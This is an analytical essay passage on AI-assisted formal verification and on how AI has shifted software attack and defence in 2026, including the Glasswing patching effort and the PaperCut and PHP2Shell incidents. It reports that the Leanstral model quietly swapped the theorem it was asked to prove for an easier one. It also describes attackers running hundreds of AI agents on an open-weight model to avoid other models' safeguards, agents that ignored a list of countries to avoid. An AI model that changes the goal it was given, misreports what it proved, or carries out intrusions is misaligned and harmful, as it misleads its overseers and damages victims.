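Formal verification covers every input, including those that nobody thought to test. An engineer first writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. For a program that sorts a list, the specification might require that the output be in order and contain exactly the items of the input. If the engineer forgets the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, and a proof that it does is valid.

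A formal proof is a chain of small steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A *proof checker* is a program that checks every step. Lean, a programming language and tool for writing proofs, has a small checker so that people can examine it. There are also several independent versions of the checker (Lean, 2026), so one may reveal a bug in another.

The checker examines every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. An AI can guess, fail repeatedly or try to cheat, and the checker will still reject an invalid proof. Demski's worry that an untrustworthy AI would supply poor defenses therefore applies less to formal proof than to most defensive technology.

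The AI can still prove the wrong thing. In his May 2026 essay *A shallow dive into formal verification*, Buterin recalls that a model called Leanstral once replaced the statement he had asked it to prove with an easier one. A person therefore has to read the final statement and the definitions behind it, which is much less reading than the whole proof. *Why Lean?* (2026) cites an estimate that 95 to 99% of proofs need no human review if people trust Lean's checker and its standard mathematical library.

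Before AI, formal proof was rare because proofs took so much work to write. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took roughly 20 person-years, or half a working day for each line of C. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to bring formal proof into mainstream software engineering. Some programmers already use AI to write proofs much faster. In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, Yoichi Hirai describes approving 200 to 600 AI-written changes to Lean proofs a day on a phone in a café. However, the number of changes only measures activity, and a person approving hundreds a day cannot be reading many of them closely.

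### A compression library with a proof

The lean-zip library is a good test of what such a proof is worth, because someone attacked it afterwards. It is a Lean version of zlib, a widely used C compression library. Ten AI agents built it and wrote its proofs without human help. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presents its main theorem: compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original. By June 2026 the developers had replaced the fixed gigabyte limit with one the user sets.

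This theorem is useful but narrow. A program that returned its input unchanged when compressing and decompressing would also satisfy it. The theorem covers only data that the library compressed, while an attacker is more likely to send a damaged or malicious file. The agents also proved other properties of the compression code and ran the library through zlib's test suite.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a search for errors that a library's Lean proofs had missed. The researcher removed the theorems and documentation so that Anthropic's Claude would not know the code was verified, then had it look for flaws. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, and in 105,823,818 runs they found no memory errors in the library's own code.

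They did find a buffer overflow in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that handles memory for every running Lean program. When a program asked for an enormous amount of memory, a calculation wrapped around to a small number and the runtime reserved far too little. The flaw affected every version of Lean up to that point, and a fix was pending when the researcher wrote. The theorem was still true, but it assumed that the runtime works.

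The second flaw was in the part of lean-zip that opens archive files, about which the agents had proved nothing. This code used the file size listed in an archive without checking it, so a tiny file could make the program try to allocate more memory than the computer had and crash. This is a *denial of service*, an attack that makes a program unavailable without taking control of it.

Both flaws lay outside what the proofs covered, which is good evidence for verification. But the proofs alone do not explain the clean result inside the library, because Lean is a memory-safe language and would have prevented most memory errors even without any proofs.

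### Proving part of Android's Binder driver

Lean-zip was new code written with proof in mind. *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus, 2026) reports a proof about existing code in Binder, the driver whose Rust version had the memory flaw. More than three billion devices use Binder, and any app can send it data. Runtime Verification asked the driver's maintainer what was worth proving. The maintainer wanted proof that no input from an app could make the driver panic, and that the driver cleaned up exactly the objects it had translated.

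By August 2026 the company had proved the first property for the part of the driver that decodes incoming objects. Whatever bytes an app sends, this code returns either a valid object or an error, and never panics. The engineers used software to convert the Rust into Lean, AI to help write the proofs, and Lean's checker to confirm them.

The conversion software could not handle one feature, a block of memory that the code can read as several different types. The engineers replaced it with an array of 40 bytes and added automatic checks that the layout matched the original. Strictly speaking, the theorem is about this modified version, and it assumes one fact about the sizes of data types without proof. The maintainer's second property and the rest of the driver remained unproved, so the theorem would not have ruled out the earlier memory flaw.

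The company's work on the translated video code was also unfinished in August. The engineers had proved the central result, that the program never reserves room for fewer items than it later writes. This rules out the flaw that attackers had used. An AI prover had found a counterexample to their first version of the statement. The engineers still had to prove four smaller results to show that no valid input makes the program panic.

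### A small core that cannot fail

Buterin does not expect anyone to verify all software. He expects AI to produce a great deal of hasty code, and thinks more bugs are acceptable where they are minor. In his essay, he divides software into a secure core and insecure edges. The edges would run in sandboxes with only the permissions they need, so a failure in one would do little harm. Developers would keep the core as small as they can and use AI to prove it correct. He would include operating system kernels, Ethereum and eventually computer hardware in the core.

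He thinks proof works best where the goal is much simpler than the program. One of his examples is the software behind a kind of zero-knowledge proof. The software is very complicated, but its main security property is just that nobody can make it accept a false result without breaking the underlying cryptography. Proof can also make code faster, because an AI can write an efficient but unreadable version and then prove that it behaves exactly like a slow version that people can understand.

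Formal proof fits d/acc because it does not require a powerful central organization. Users can check a proof themselves, and Buterin runs Leanstral on his own laptop, though slowly.

Much of the essay is about how verification fails. Often the developers proved only part of a system. In November 2025, a researcher found that libcrux, a partly verified cryptography library, produced different keys and signatures on different machines from the same input. The developers had not finished the proof for one type of processor. In other cases, developers left out an important property. In 2011, researchers found errors in code from CompCert, a verified C compiler, because its model of the processor omitted a limit on the size of certain numbers.

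A specification can also be wrong from the start. Buterin grants that ten versions of Ethereum's software could be provably equivalent and all contain the same fatal flaw. Bankless reported that the cryptocurrency Zcash had a flaw in its rules for private transactions that could have let someone create counterfeit coins. Zcash's cryptography proved only that each transaction followed those rules.

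Hardware can leak secrets even when the software is perfect. A nearby attacker may be able to work out a device's secret key by measuring its power use over many encryptions. A proof can address this only through a mathematical model of what the attacker can measure, and real devices leak in ways that the usual models omit.

Buterin proposes guarding against mistaken specifications by stating the same intention in several ways, such as tests, data types and theorems, and having the computer check that they agree. This catches many errors, but not when every version contains the same misunderstanding.

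### How far proof scales

Buterin predicts that bugs will prove avoidable, at least in secure cores. The work so far supports this for small programs with clear goals, but large systems are much harder, as an example from his own field shows. *Verifying zkEVMs* (Hicks, 2026) describes an effort to verify software that would let Ethereum users check transactions without rerunning them. After many teams had worked on it for over a year, Hicks still called their target a "large, complex, and unstable stack." Instability makes verification harder because the proofs need repair as developers change the code.

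Runtime Verification tried the first stage of its conversion on all of the Linux kernel's Rust, about 92,000 lines. No language feature stopped it, and 27 of the 28 large failures had the same cause, which the company regards as a matter of routine engineering to fix. But this stage only prepares code for proof. The feature that blocked the Binder work causes problems at the next stage, and it also appears in the company's other most valuable targets.

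Some important programs have no specification. *BTC Verified Formalizing the Bitcoin Protocol* (2026) presents proofs about a model of Bitcoin but warns that they cannot guarantee anything about Bitcoin Core, the software people run. Many developers treat Bitcoin Core's code as the definition of correct behavior, and the paper concedes that they are right. However good AI becomes at writing proofs, it would then have no independent specification to check the code against. The main difficulty is now deciding what to prove and connecting the proof to the code that runs.

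Many of the people reporting progress have a stake in it. Runtime Verification sells audits and verification. De Moura is Lean's chief architect and works for Amazon's cloud business, and Vander Stoep's figures come from Google and describe its own program. Anyone can rerun a Lean proof, so these interests cast little doubt on the theorems. They matter more for claims about cost and for the choice of which projects to publicize. For instance, Runtime Verification has stated exactly what its Binder theorem leaves out, but not how many hours of skilled work the proof took.

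## Attack and repair in the field: who has gained from AI so far

Most of the world's software will run without proofs for years, so its safety depends on who finds the flaws first and how quickly repairs reach the machines that need them. In 2026, AI sped up both attack and repair. Developers who control their own code and can ship updates quickly gained a great deal, as did attackers, mainly against organizations that are slow to install patches.

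### Why AI could favor either side

An attacker needs only one flaw, so a defender has to worry about all of them. Failed attempts do an attacker little harm, so a program that tries thousands of targets can be worth running even if it rarely succeeds. System owners also install patches slowly, so attackers can keep exploiting flaws long after developers have fixed them.

Developers, however, see their own code first and can search it for flaws before release. An intruder who gets in still has to steal passwords, reach other machines and avoid notice, and defenders can catch the intrusion at any of those steps. Once every machine has the repair for a flaw, no attacker can use that flaw again.

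Finding subtle software flaws used to require scarce human experts, and an attacker could spend months of expert time looking for a single one. *The zero-days are numbered*, by Firefox maker Mozilla, argues that this advantage shrinks as finding flaws takes less expert time, because a program has a finite number of flaws and defenders can now hope to find them all. Defenders can succeed only if developers add new flaws more slowly than they remove old ones. Mozilla also warns that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand.

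Others argue that the offense-defense balance rarely changes much. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither died out nor overwhelmed the economy, possibly because attackers also have to defend themselves. A criminal gang, for example, has its own servers to protect. This history is a good reason to doubt predictions of collapse. But a stable average can hide large changes for particular victims. An even match between the world's intelligence agencies does not protect a school with no security staff.

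### What a faster patch changes

Suppose developers take 10 days to write a patch for a flaw, and owners take another 30 to install it everywhere. The developers disclose the flaw when they release the patch, and attackers then need 3 days to build an exploit. The last machine to update is exposed to a working exploit for 30 − 3 = 27 days. If AI writes the patch in an hour, the patch and the exploit both arrive sooner, but the last machine is still exposed for 27 days.

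| Case | Patch released | Exploit ready | Last machine updated | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | Day 15 | Day 18 | Day 45 | 27 days |
| Patch written in an hour | Day 5 | Day 8 | Day 35 | 27 days |
| Exploit built in four hours | Day 15 | Day 15 | Day 45 | Almost 30 days |
| Installation takes 5 days | Day 15 | Day 18 | Day 20 | 2 days |
| Word leaks on day 5 | Day 15 | Day 8 | Day 45 | 37 days |

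These numbers are only illustrative, and they describe the slowest owner. If owners update at an even pace over the 30 days, the average machine is exposed for about 12 days. The 45-minute patches of the AI Cyber Challenge would not shorten the exposure in the starting case. They would help if word of the flaw leaked early, because patching in an hour instead of ten days would cut the exposure from 37 days back to 27.

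Installing repairs faster helps far more, but owners have reasons to wait. A hasty repair can break the service it is meant to protect. This happened to many of the AI defenders in the matches between agents.

### Thousands of flaws and a few hundred patches

In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The company gave selected defenders access through a program called Project Glasswing instead of releasing the model to the public. The program's first members included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. By late May, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

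Firefox is the clearest success. An earlier Claude model had helped Mozilla fix 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. Mythos Preview then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla wrote that the model could find every kind of flaw that people can, but had found none that an elite human researcher could not have found. Attackers usually have to combine several such flaws to take over a computer, because Firefox runs each website in a sandbox that they must first escape. Mozilla had enough engineers to fix all 271 flaws, and it controls Firefox's releases.

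Repairs are much slower in the open-source projects that Anthropic searched itself. By November 2, its models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12% of those reported.

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Its count of reports fell between October and November because many turned out to describe the same bugs, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Maintainers may have fixed some flaws without Anthropic noticing, but a released patch counts as a success in these counts even if nobody has installed it.

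By May, maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 most serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, since most of the reports were recent. More than five months later, the share for flaws of all severities was 12%. Maintainers were not catching up, though this doesn't mean they had stopped fixing flaws, since new reports had kept arriving.

Companies repairing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product used a weaker, publicly available model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the difference is largely because open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and careful coordination. If so, repairs are held up by a shortage of people who can check a patch and take responsibility for it, and a better bug finder makes that shortage worse. Anthropic later said it would shift its support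 from finding flaws toward disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patches.

### The burden of good bug reports

Before AI models became good at this work, maintainers complained mostly about false reports. Anyone could generate a plausible one in seconds, and a maintainer had to spend hours showing it was wrong. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how this changed within a few months, as the models improved and Mozilla's engineers learned to run them at scale and filter out the noise.

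Accurate reports burden maintainers too. Anthropic found that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, counting only the flaws they had patched. Some asked the company to report more slowly. By November, maintainers had not yet responded to 1,452 of its reports, or 29%.

A genuine report also comes with a deadline. By convention, the finder publishes the flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The deadline is meant to stop companies from ignoring reports, and it made sense when reports were rare. But a volunteer who receives thirty at once may not be able to fix every flaw in time, and publishing the unfixed ones would help attackers.

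One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expects its own releases to keep growing. The staff who install patches have to test each one, so finding vulnerabilities faster adds work to what was already the slowest step.

### PaperCut: a break-in four hours after starting

On August 27, 2026, the maker of PaperCut, a program that manages office and school printers, disclosed two flaws in it and had a patched version available. Four days later, an attacker began working on the flaws. GreyNoise, a security company that runs decoy machines to attract and study attackers, had been tracking the attacker since July and reconstructed the campaign.

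The attacker, who probably speaks Russian, started with an empty workspace and broke into a real victim just under four hours later. The full campaign began the next morning and reached 11 organizations in its first 26 seconds. By the end of September 2, the attacker had compromised at least 440 PaperCut systems at 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. Hundreds of AI agents carried out the attacks. They ran in OpenAI's Codex software but used an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the safeguards on American companies' models did not stop them.

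The attacker gained full control of the wider network at only 12 organizations. This is partly a success for defense, since a break-in is only the first step of an attack. GreyNoise and its partners warned victims, and in at least one case a Cloudflare firewall stopped the attack. But the attacker had not yet followed up on every break-in when GreyNoise last looked. Where the attacker did gain full control, it took 5 to 144 minutes. GreyNoise could not tell whether the aim was to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access to someone else.

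The attacker also had trouble controlling the agents, which broke into systems in South Africa and Brazil even though both countries were on a list of 28 to avoid.

The PaperCut attacks are stronger evidence about the patch gap than about AI's ability to discover flaws, because the developers had already found and fixed the flaws involved. Owners who updated within four days were safe. Others were slower, and AI let one person attack hundreds of them within two days. Nearly half of the compromised systems belonged to schools and other educational organizations, which GreyNoise attributes to PaperCut's customer base.

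### PHP2Shell: word gets out before the patch

In October, researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run programs on a server without logging in. PHP's developers scheduled the fix for October 21. By then, rumors were circulating that working exploits had leaked, and some websites had gone offline as a precaution (Tsai, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

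Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that Amazon later found that someone had tried to exploit PHP2Shell against one of its decoy servers on October 17, four days before the patch. This resembles the last row of the table. Developers can take their time fixing a flaw while it is secret, but after a leak, users have no patch to install until the developers finish it.

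A day after the release, the search company Censys counted over 41 million publicly accessible internet services still running vulnerable versions of PHP. Only about a million had the fix. Yet dozens of experts knew of no successful attack by October 23, according to Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*. Most of the circulating exploits worked only in laboratory conditions, because a standard protection against memory errors blocked them on real servers. Researchers at the company VulnCheck showed that an attacker could overcome that protection, though with considerable effort.

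Real attacks came a few days later. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) records the first success against its decoys on October 28, a week after the patch. By that evening, GreyNoise had seen two successes in 209,276 attempts. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported the same day that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and reached a network linked to the US government. Skilled attackers with a chosen target had evidently succeeded where the mass of automated attempts had failed. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described a similar split.

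In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. The emergency was real, since attack attempts began before there was a patch and at least one serious breach followed, but the damage was much smaller than the headlines suggested. An older layer of protection gave defenders time. Fast patching doesn't explain the quiet first days, when only about one service in forty had the fix. Security staff also had to separate real attacks from a flood of broken exploits, and even the security company Sophos reported a successful attack and then retracted the report.

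### How long a head start lasts

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it judged that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It also expected other developers to build similar models soon. Restricted access therefore gives defenders a temporary head start, and the benefit depends on how much they can repair before attackers get comparable models.

According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The US government's testing center, CAISI, also found the previous version of GLM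 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

With a lag of six to seven months from April, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive in October or November. Mozilla had time to fix 271 flaws before then, but most of the open-source projects needed longer. By early November, they had patched about an eighth of the flaws reported to them. Test scores are a rough guide, though, because a model with the same score would not necessarily find the same flaws.

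The head start also does little to protect users from flaws that developers have already fixed, because a patch gives attackers information about the flaw it removes. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches and 21 patches for the core of Windows, and the model built 8 working exploits from each set. Attackers can also do this with other models. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

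Each fix from Project Glasswing starts a new race to install it. Developers could shorten the race by shipping each fix as soon as they write it, or by keeping security work private until release. Commenters on Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) raised both ideas. Private work would make open-source projects somewhat less open, a real drawback for communities that rely on outsiders to review their code.

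Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* goes further and argues that open models have already settled the question of restricted access. It cites a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. "Moot" is too strong, since a few months helped Firefox a lot, but restriction cannot be a lasting defense if the lead is this short.

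### Should a few companies choose the defenders?

Buterin's case for AI bug finders assumed that everyone would have them. Under Project Glasswing, one company, Anthropic, decided who counted as a defender, and it began with some of the world's largest corporations. That conflicts with the "decentralized" part of d/acc. It also requires trusting the motives of a company that sells security products. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* noted that some observers suspected Anthropic simply lacked the computing power for a public release.

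The benefits reach people outside Glasswing, because anyone can install a patch for Firefox or an open-source library. Anthropic has also published some of its methods and planned to release models of this class generally once it had better safeguards. A restriction that ends after a few months and leaves behind public patches is fairly easy to reconcile with d/acc. A permanent license for approved defenders would be harder to reconcile, because small developers would depend on the gatekeeper for the security of their own code.

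Open-weight models fit Buterin's principle better because a volunteer can run one without asking permission, though the PaperCut attacker could do the same. The schools in that campaign would have gained little from a bug finder, open-weight or not. They needed someone to install an existing update, or a supplier that installed it for them.

### Devices that nobody updates

In an April essay on Schneier on Security, the security researcher Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan say they expect defense to win "eventually, probably." They separate systems by how easily people can patch them and check the result. Phones, browsers and large internet services should do well because their makers can send out updates quickly. Cars, refrigerators, electrical transformers and old banking systems are harder to update, and some devices never receive a patch. Schneier and Raghavan think there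 could be a few years of constant hacks before continuous patching becomes normal.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large international group of researchers, however, found it uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from AI. Events since April have not settled the question, partly because nobody can count the attacks that a repair prevented. For example, there is no list of people protected by the Firefox fixes to compare with GreyNoise's list of 395 victims of one campaign.

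For equipment that owners cannot patch, Schneier and Raghavan recommend strict firewalls and no open connection to the internet. Formal proof could make the next generation of such devices safer, but it does not protect a transformer already in service. Someone also has to maintain the firewall. In the breach that Corvin reported, the attackers used PHP2Shell to get in through the firewalls themselves.
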